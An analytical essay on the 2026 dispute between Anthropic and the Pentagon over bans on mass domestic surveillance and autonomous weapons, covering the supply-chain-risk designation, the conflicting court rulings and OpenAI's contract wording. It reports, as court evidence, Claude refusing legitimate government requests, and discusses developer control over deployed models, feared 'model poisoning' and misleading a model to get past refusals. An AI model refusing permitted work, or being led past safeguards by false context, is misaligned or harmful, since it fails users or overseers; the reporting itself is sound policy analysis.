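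The last days of the negotiation were about qualifying phrases. The Pentagon had offered to promise not to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but it added words such as "as appropriate", according to The Atlantic's reporting, excerpted in Briefly's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon*. That qualifier lets the Pentagon judge when the promise applies, much as Directive 3000.09 lets it judge what "appropriate levels" of human judgement are. Amodei told Michael that one draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Anthropic complained of "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" in a public statement quoted in OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

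In a leaked internal memo, summarised in RoboRhythms' *Amodei’s Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake*, Amodei told employees that the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to delete one disputed phrase, about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He called this "very suspicious" because the phrase covered the use that worried the company most. The Atlantic similarly reports that Anthropic learned on the final afternoon that the Pentagon still wanted to analyse bulk data collected from Americans. If both accounts are correct, the two sides were arguing about a fairly specific activity by the end. But the memo gives only Anthropic's side, and the Pentagon might have wanted to delete the phrase because it objected to any limit beyond the law.

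*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026) records that Anthropic did not accept the terms by the deadline, that the government retaliated, and that federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the retaliatory measures. The two sides kept negotiating anyway. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Only a few phrases may have been left to settle, but they could decide whether the bans had any force.

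### Why Anthropic kept the two bans

Amodei (2026) gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published the day before the deadline. He supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but argues that surveillance law is out of date. His example is that the government can buy data on Americans without a warrant, which AI can combine into a picture of anyone's life. He writes that such surveillance, where legal, is legal "only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI.

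Anthropic gave a more technical reason in the private talks. It thought that if the military used Claude for mass surveillance, Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. He called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually become critical too. But he wrote that today's best models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them, and that they would also need guardrails that don't yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

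The reliability argument is a good answer to the complaint that a software company has no business setting military policy. Manufacturers often know more than their customers about how a product fails, and one that expects its product to kill the wrong people can reasonably decline to sell it for that purpose. But the argument has a gap because, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company had never tested Claude for either forbidden use. It knew that Claude makes mistakes in general, but it apparently had no results showing how Claude performs as part of a weapon. The Pentagon could reply that it tests models itself and has its own review process for autonomous weapons, but that reply is weaker because a senior official can waive the review.

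Anthropic's argument about surveillance is harder to defend on grounds of expertise. Whether the law has fallen behind technology is a political question, and Anthropic has no better claim to settle it than anyone else. But the company was declining to supply its product for surveillance, not stopping the government from conducting it. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions, "not private companies", and that it was free to choose other contractors. He repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier without disrupting operations, and promised to keep Claude available in the meantime on the terms Anthropic had proposed.

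That offer is hard to reconcile with the accusation that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations, because a company seeking control would not usually help its customer leave. Still, the Pentagon could not leave quickly. According to Anthropic's complaint, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems at the time. That gave Anthropic more bargaining power than an ordinary supplier, whether or not the company meant to use it.

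### How the military has used Claude

Anthropic has confirmed the general kinds of work Claude does for national security agencies. Amodei's statement lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. It doesn't name any specific missions, and the public knows about those mainly from the press.

American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. *A 'Vibe Battle' Shattered Pentagon's Tie with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude played a role in the operation but does not make clear what the role was. According to a March article in Fortune (2026), Michael said on a podcast that Anthropic had asked Palantir after the raid whether the military had used its AI.

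The court order describes what appears to be the same episode without naming the operation. An Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor about the use of Claude, and the Pentagon took it as a challenge. The administrative record did not show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. So there is good evidence that the two sides discussed Claude's part in a military operation, but the claim that Claude helped to capture Maduro still rests on press reports.

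The reports about Iran are more specific. The Wall Street Journal reported that Claude was involved in planning the American strikes that began at the end of February. According to The Intercept, the Journal reported in March that U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude in the bombing campaign for tasks including "target identification". Central Command did so after Hegseth had announced his ban on Anthropic, although in the same announcement he told the company to keep supplying the military for up to six months.

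When Bloomberg News asked Amodei about a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know whether the military had used Claude. His answer shows that the head of the company could not rule out Claude's involvement, though it is not evidence that Claude was involved. Anthropic also relied on news reports about its own product in its March complaint, which states that the Pentagon was "reportedly" using Claude in its most important missions.

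None of these reported uses clearly broke Anthropic's policy. Capturing a foreign president is not surveillance of Americans, and a model that proposes targets for officers to approve is not a fully autonomous weapon. Michael wrote that the terms of service "clearly permitted" the use that the Anthropic executive had asked about. Anthropic's red lines did not bar the use of Claude in lethal operations, though some people thought they did.

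### Whether the bans could have stopped anything

Anthropic's policy would have forbidden ranking a city's likely protesters even if the Pentagon's lawyers had approved it. The Pentagon evidently saw the policy's bans as a constraint, because Michael objected in an internal memorandum to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". It spent months trying to get rid of them, even though it could have signed them and quietly ignored them, knowing that Anthropic could not check.

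The most likely explanation is that government officials mostly follow the contracts they sign. Their lawyers read the terms, and a project that plainly violates one is harder to approve. The two forbidden uses, profiling a whole population and building a language model into a weapon, would also probably take months and involve many people, including employees of partner companies that had accepted Anthropic's policy. Any of them could point out the ban or tell a reporter that the military was ignoring it. A written term has a reasonable chance of preventing a programme of that size, but is much less likely to stop a small unit from misusing the model for an afternoon.

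This kind of protection depends on people inside the system recognising a breach, but the boundaries of the bans were not obvious. Anthropic's brief describes a policy that "broadly prohibited" Claude's use in connection with lethal autonomous warfare, but Amodei's statement defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". The narrower wording seems to allow an officer to approve each target in a few seconds, which the broader wording might prohibit. The Pentagon's users would be the first to decide which reading to follow, and Anthropic could disagree only if it heard about the decision.

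Outsiders are even less able to judge. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker argues that the dispute is partly about how little the public knows of these companies' contracts with defence and intelligence agencies. Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its military usage policies.

Anthropic could try to learn more by asking its partners, as it apparently did after the Venezuela raid. But the Pentagon treated that question as a hostile act, and Michael cited it among his reasons for calling the company a security risk. Other suppliers will have noticed, and a developer that cannot monitor its model and faces serious consequences for asking about it will probably ask less often.

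If Anthropic had discovered a breach, it would have had few options. Its complaint might have been against a partner company rather than the Pentagon. The better option was to withhold the next model. Anthropic cannot update a deployed model, so the Pentagon has to come back for a new one whenever it wants an improvement, and the field moves so fast that an old model soon loses much of its value. This gives Anthropic leverage, but it works slowly and would not affect the model already in use.

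The customer could also ask Anthropic to change the policy, and Anthropic agreed to do so for most of the restrictions. The last two remained only because the company was willing to lose the Pentagon's business over them.

### OpenAI's criticism of usage policies

When OpenAI defended its Pentagon agreement on 28 February, it criticised developers that relied on usage policies as their main safeguard in national security work. It wrote that other labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails", and that its own agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. The court's findings in August supported much of this criticism. Anthropic had kept some safeguards in Claude Gov, including the model's training and a monitoring tool, but it couldn't read the tool's results, so the tool gave it no protection against misuse.

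Faced with the same demand, OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and negotiated technical safeguards in return, while Anthropic rejected similar wording because existing laws might leave loopholes, The Decoder explains. Technical safeguards need a rule to enforce, and a developer whose contract allows all lawful uses may struggle to justify blocking a lawful request. Anthropic's rule was stricter, but the company had no means of enforcing it.

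Amodei had attacked OpenAI's approach the day before that post, in the leaked memo, calling the safety layer in its Pentagon deal "safety theater". He argued that refusals are unreliable because a user can misinform the model about the data it is analysing. An analyst could say, for instance, that a set of American phone records belonged to foreign agents. Amodei also argued that Hegseth could change the policy on human involvement in weapons by himself. He later apologised for the memo, though not necessarily for these arguments. They are sound reasons to doubt OpenAI's safeguards, but they do not address OpenAI's criticism of Anthropic's. An analyst who lied to Claude about the phone records would have broken Anthropic's policy without Anthropic knowing.

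## The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the court rulings

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to give way. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from every federal agency and anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or he might treat it as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without. Hegseth didn't suggest at the meeting that the models were unsafe or insecure, according to an account that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed.

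At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline and a day after Amodei publicly refused, President Trump posted an order for "EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies that already used it, such as the Pentagon, six months to stop. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude even for its accounting.

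Civilian agencies started complying within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and GSA suspended Anthropic's models on the AI service it runs for other agencies. Someone at the State Department gave instructions to "strip them out as a sub", meaning a subcontractor.

The Pentagon produced its formal justification afterwards. On Monday 2 March, Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk. Hegseth signed the designation the next day, and Anthropic heard about it on 4 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

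Over a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stayed in place, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Those are the company's own forecasts, and a court suspended most of the measures within a month, so the full cost is unknown.

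### What the two statutes allow

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Congress enacted the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The statute lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, such as those used in intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. It describes the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system.

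Before using § 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The exclusion applies to contractors and subcontractors on systems covered by the statute, but not to other agencies or a defence contractor's unrelated business. Just Security pointed out that Hegseth's statements went far beyond what the statute would allow.

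The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) sets out the statute's terms. Like the first statute, it covers sabotage and malicious functions, but the threat can come from "any person", not only an adversary. It also covers the risk that this person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to disrupt or manipulate how it works. An agency that makes the necessary findings can refuse to buy from the supplier and bar its contractors from using the supplier in their work for the agency.

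Under § 4713, the agency must normally notify the supplier and let it respond before deciding. If there is an urgent national security interest, the agency head may postpone both steps. A challenge to a § 4713 decision goes directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic could contest the § 3252 designation in an ordinary trial court.

### The California judgment

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, issued a *Preliminary Injunction Order* that stopped the government from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's order or the § 3252 designation while the case continued. The order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until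 the Washington court had ruled.

On 27 August, Lin decided most of the case in Anthropic's favour. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Her best evidence was Michael's memorandum, in which he had written that the risk from Anthropic grew as the company used the negotiations for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and there was no record of anyone at the Pentagon calling them a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public.

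Other government actions were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael was still hoping to sign a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin disagreed, partly because the Pentagon had said it feared hidden changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She read this as conceding that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms. This inference is weaker than the rest of her reasoning, because the refusal may have caused the Pentagon's distrust. But her concern about where the government's position could lead was reasonable. When she asked whether ending a contract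 solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to answer the factual case against it beforehand. An answer could have made a difference, because Michael's main fear was mistaken. He had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", but the government did not dispute that Anthropic had no access to deployed models.

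The government gradually changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the danger from model updates. In the final briefs, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version.

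But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic in particular, and Lin found that this distrust came from the company's questions and public criticism.

Lin concluded that § 3252 is about covert acts and hacking, and that a company openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotaging anything. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its records contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from the official who was negotiating the contract, although the Pentagon's own rules assign that job to its intelligence under secretary. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, and admitted that no statute authorised it.

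Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin decided that the company should get a permanent injunction and have the designation set aside. Neither remedy would prevent the Pentagon from lawfully ending its business with Anthropic.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued against this judgment on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. He agreed with Lin that the words "national security" should not end judicial review. But he thought she had underestimated the uncertainty for the military when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the Pentagon must be able to demand more from a supplier it relies on.

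That is a good reason to change suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but a weaker one for also barring contractors from using Claude. The government's best answer was that cancelling its own contracts would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, and Claude did reach the Pentagon largely through other companies' platforms. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum did not mention this problem and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to provide ways to handle it.

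### The Washington ruling

The judges in Washington deferred much more to the Pentagon. On 8 April, they refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against the harm of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". So defence contractors still could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts, even though Anthropic had won an injunction in California two weeks earlier.

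At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas was willing to set aside the allegation that the government was abandoning in California. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he told Anthropic's side to forget about "the kill switch in real time", because the Pentagon would still be concerned that the "model is unpredictable". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

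On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk covered by § 4713. He summarised the evidence in three points:

- Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks.
- These restrictions had stopped Claude, more than once, from doing what government users asked.
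- A dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's contractual bans applied to a military operation abroad while it was under way, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as it needed.

Katsas rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. He also rejected the due process claim, because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had given it a fair chance to object.

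Lin had decided that a chance to object afterwards was not enough unless there was a real emergency. She had relied on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit itself had made nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the government had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court required the government to give notice and a chance to respond before applying the label. It is not obvious why an American company with a security clearance should get less warning, although § 4713 expressly allows an agency to delay notice when the need is urgent.

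Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts' readings also differ most on that definition.

### Why the courts reached opposite conclusions

Both courts could be right about Anthropic's control over Claude, because they considered different stages. Lin found that Anthropic could not access a model that the Pentagon was already running. Katsas considered whether Anthropic had shaped the model's behaviour before delivering it, which it clearly had by training it. A refusal trained into Claude would still work on a classified network that Anthropic could never access.

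Whether that influence is a supply-chain risk depends partly on the wording of the statutes. Section 3252 requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and it is very hard to describe a restriction that a company announces openly in those terms. Section 4713 doesn't require the company to be an adversary, and one could say that a trained refusal "manipulates" how the product works.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's words describe a different sort of threat. I'd expect a court to find this objection persuasive if it read "otherwise manipulate" together with the words around it, which refer to sabotage and malicious functions. On the majority's reading, a manufacturer's fitting a safety catch to its own product could count as manipulating it.

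The courts also gave different accounts of the same events. The best-documented case of Claude refusing government work, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial model, so it is weak evidence of how the military's version would behave. Lin also found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. She saw only an executive's comment about the overseas operation, which had led to nothing.

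Lin's account of these events is more detailed and makes them look less alarming. But the majority accepted that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job, and asked whether he had stayed within his authority. Because it deferred to him that much, a few ambiguous incidents were enough, and it did not have to find that Anthropic was likely to interfere.

### What the ruling means for other developers

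In answering the free speech claim, Katsas explained why the exclusion did not punish speech. His answer does not mean that the Pentagon can exclude any supplier that refuses a term it considers essential, because the Pentagon still had to show a risk under the statute. On that question, he relied on the restrictions in the model, the earlier refusals and the dispute over an operation. A developer with a ban in its contract but no history of refusals or disputes could argue that its case is different.

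If I were a developer, though, I wouldn't find that very reassuring. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and all of those models sometimes refuse legitimate ones. A dispute over an operation can start when an executive asks a partner how the military used the model. The Pentagon could probably put together a similar file on almost any supplier that insisted on a limit. The requirement to consider less intrusive measures may not help much either, since the majority upheld the exclusion based on the same thin memorandum that Lin had criticised.

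The ruling also makes technical safeguards riskier for the developer than written ones. Katsas's first two points were about restrictions inside the model, which, unlike a written ban, can stop a task while someone is relying on it. A developer that enforces its restrictions technically, as critics of usage policies recommend, therefore gives the Pentagon better evidence for excluding it. The Pentagon doesn't have to use that evidence; it accepted OpenAI's technical safeguards on the day it turned against Anthropic. Whether a developer is excluded may therefore depend on whether officials trust it, which would leave it poorly placed to refuse their demands.

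On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argues that he skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

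Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few for a forecast, and appeals courts grant very few petitions for rehearing by the full court. The court had not acted on this one by 20 November.

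Until it does, the two decisions can stand together because they concern separate designations. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's other business, including sales to civilian agencies. In practice the line between Pentagon work and other business may be less clear, because companies that depend on defence contracts tend to be cautious. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

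### Whether a developer can withdraw its model

A developer that discovers a forbidden use is supposed to be able to stop supplying the customer as a last resort. The Washington Post reported that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude running if Anthropic withdrew it, which casts doubt on whether a developer can do so.

Public statements from the same period make that account believable. Trump warned that if Anthropic was not helpful during the phase-out, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply", with civil and criminal consequences. Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk and declared in the same post that it "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months.

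The government would hardly need those powers for a model it already had, because Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed Claude model. The company could immediately withhold only new models and technical support.

Compelling Anthropic to provide those would be harder, because its employees would have to train a new version of Claude, perhaps without the restrictions they believed in. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so the courts in these cases never had to decide whether the Defense Production Act authorizes such an order. Anthropic didn't test the question either, because it had promised to keep Claude available while the Pentagon moved to another supplier.

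Termination is therefore a poor way to stop a use that is already happening. A developer that ran the model on its own servers could cut off access itself, but Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to make sure that no supplier has that ability. Having it would also be evidence of the danger that Michael alleged, and Anthropic won in California partly because it could show that it didn't have it.

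## OpenAI's agreement: what the wording forbids

On 28 February 2026, the day after signing its deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI published three red lines and part of the contract. Two of the red lines match the ones Anthropic had refused to give up. The third rules out high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems that score citizens on their behaviour. OpenAI stated all three without exceptions, but the contract wording has several. Here is each red line beside the closest wording in OpenAI's post:

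| Red line | Contract wording | When the ban applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information" | Only if the monitoring is unconstrained and the information is private |
| No directing autonomous weapons | The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" | Only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
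| No high-stakes automated decisions | The model may not "assume other high-stakes decisions" | Only where existing rules require a person's approval |

### The February clauses

The published language first permits the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", as long as each use complies with "applicable law", fits "operational requirements" and follows "well-established" safety and oversight protocols. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that these qualifications add almost nothing, because "applicable law" repeats "lawful", the military decides what its operations require, and it could probably write the protocols too. This is right about the first two qualifications. "Well-established" might give OpenAI a little more, since the Pentagon could hardly describe a new protocol that way, but the published text doesn't identify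 any protocols.

The weapons ban depends on a rule that requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 may not require it. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out that this doesn't mean a person must approve each use of force. A court might treat "control" and "judgment" as equivalent because, as Just Security notes, people often use such terms interchangeably. Even then, the Pentagon would decide how much judgment was appropriate.

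The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so its rule on human judgement wouldn't cover an AI agent that attacked an enemy's power grid by itself. The contract's ban would apply to such an agent only if it counted as an autonomous weapon and some other rule required human control. The clause does forbid something, because the Pentagon promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" on nuclear weapons, but that too is existing Pentagon policy.

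The clause on high-stakes decisions works the same way. A system that scored citizens automatically would cross OpenAI's red line, but it would breach the clause only if an existing rule required a person to approve the scores.

On surveillance, the February text lists authorities the Pentagon must already obey, including the Fourth Amendment, FISA and Executive Order 12333. It then bans unconstrained monitoring "as consistent with these authorities". The phrase is oddly worded, but it seems to ban only monitoring that those authorities already prohibit. The text also bans use for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit it.

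A contract term that restates the law makes illegal use a breach of contract as well, but it doesn't restrict lawful use. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, summarised the published terms as "all lawful purposes. The end." According to Howard and Versweyveld, Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, described the language after "all lawful use" as "window dressing".

A military unit might want to buy location and browsing data on a city's residents and rank them by how likely they are to protest. The Pentagon's manual treats information for sale as publicly available, so Pentagon lawyers could argue that the data isn't "private information". If that failed, they could argue that the project is constrained because it has a stated purpose and rules for handling the data. If the unit described the project as protecting a base, it could also argue that the clause on private information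 didn't apply, because that clause covers "intelligence activities". The ranking might still be illegal under the Privacy Act or the rules protecting peaceful protest, but OpenAI's February text would add no further obstacle.

Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) identified this gap within a day. Anthropic had tried to close it in its own talks. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the military can use public information only for authorised national security missions, and can't target Americans "without a lawful defense or intelligence purpose". The spokesperson was mostly describing existing law, and conceded that a lawful purpose would be enough.

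### The backlash and the March amendment

Many of OpenAI's users and employees objected to the deal. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time, and many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, wrote publicly that he didn't think "this deal was worth it" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). On the Saturday night, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions on X. Asked whether he worried about a later dispute with the Pentagon over what is legal, he said he did, and that OpenAI would "take on that fight" if it had to.

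Altman then approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop*. On Monday 2 March OpenAI published two new sentences. The first states that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" (roughly, citizens and permanent residents). The second states that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Altman told employees that the company had been wrong to rush the announcement, and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

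The new sentences are much better for OpenAI than the February text. They don't contain the words "unconstrained" or "private", and they explicitly mention purchased data. They also don't contain the word "mass", so on their face they cover the deliberate monitoring of a single American. Bullock called the new wording a "significant improvement" on surveillance, but added that it didn't address autonomous weapons and wasn't presented as doing so.

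It is less clear when the amendment became binding. Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it. OpenAI's post says the two sides worked together to add the language to their agreement, but doesn't mention a signature. In September a company spokesperson told The Intercept that OpenAI's restrictions, including the one on mass domestic surveillance, are "reflected in our signed agreement". The spokesperson was describing the red lines rather than the wording of the March amendment, so the statement makes a later signature likely but doesn't confirm it.

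The Pentagon had apparently just refused Anthropic's request for a limit on bought data. A Pentagon official told Axios that the amendment proved the quarrel with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and blamed Anthropic's "personal vendettas". That may partly explain the difference, but the wording OpenAI got also has qualifications that Anthropic might not have accepted.

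### "Intentionally", "deliberate" and "consistent with applicable laws"

Tillipman notes that the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could either reinforce the surveillance ban or limit it. The rest of the published agreement defines its limits by referring to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. Tillipman therefore reads the phrase as another such reference, which would make the ban depend on those laws.

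There is a practical reason to think the Pentagon reads it this way too. Military investigators sometimes get a court's permission to monitor an American they suspect of spying. Without the opening phrase, the ban would seem to stop them from using OpenAI's models for this, which the Pentagon probably didn't intend. But if the phrase allows that surveillance because it is lawful, it may also allow other lawful surveillance.

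OpenAI has a good argument, though, that the amendment bans more than illegal surveillance. The Pentagon's lawyers already believed that buying Americans' data was legal, so there would have been little reason to mention bought data if the amendment banned only illegal surveillance. Courts generally try to read a contract so that each part has some effect, and the mention of bought data has little effect unless it forbids something the Pentagon could otherwise do. The March text is probably stronger than its harshest critics claim, but OpenAI would have to persuade the Pentagon or a tribunal of that.

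A ban limited by the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also may not cover incidental collection, even when an agency knows beforehand that it will gather Americans' data. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, gives the example of U.S. Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of those users were American, the military would have had location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

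Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to cover such foreseeable results or has procedures for handling them. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called the word a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*.

Even "surveillance" may cover less than it seems to. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would use the word for building files on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson isn't neutral, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but Laperruque makes much the same point about the law, explaining that the government has long used the word for collecting data, not for searching data it already has. The amendment partly addresses this problem by covering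 the "use" of bought data as well as its purchase, but it doesn't mention data the government obtained in other ways, such as from its own records.

Under the March text, the unit that wants to rank a city's residents has a much weaker case. It would be buying data on Americans in order to score each of them, so it could hardly call the scores incidental. Its lawyers would have to argue that the ban doesn't cover lawful projects, or that scoring people from data it already has isn't tracking, surveillance or monitoring. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against the project.

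But suppose the unit asks the model to search the same data for signs that foreign agents are organising the protests. The model would still go through everyone's records, and it would probably flag some Americans only because of where they had been. Because the stated target is foreign, the Pentagon could say it wasn't deliberately monitoring Americans. The two projects could use the same data and produce similar lists of names, differing only in their stated purpose.

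### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

On 2 March OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, named the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Nolan. This limit could be more reliable than the surveillance ban, because it depends on whether an agency has access to the models, not on what "surveillance" means. Two of the three agencies, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, have admitted buying Americans' data.

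However, the exclusion isn't in either of the sentences OpenAI published. Carson told The Intercept he didn't believe it was in the contract, because it would stop the military from using the models for intelligence analysis it needed for the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, said a real restriction on the NSA would be in the contract, not a tweet. Neither had seen the full text, so their doubts are informed guesses.

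A binding exclusion would still have gaps. Laperruque asks what happens in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, and whether an excluded agency could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a task for it. Ordinary military commands can also buy data themselves. Special Operations Command, for example, bought the prayer app's data, and it isn't one of the agencies Mulligan named.

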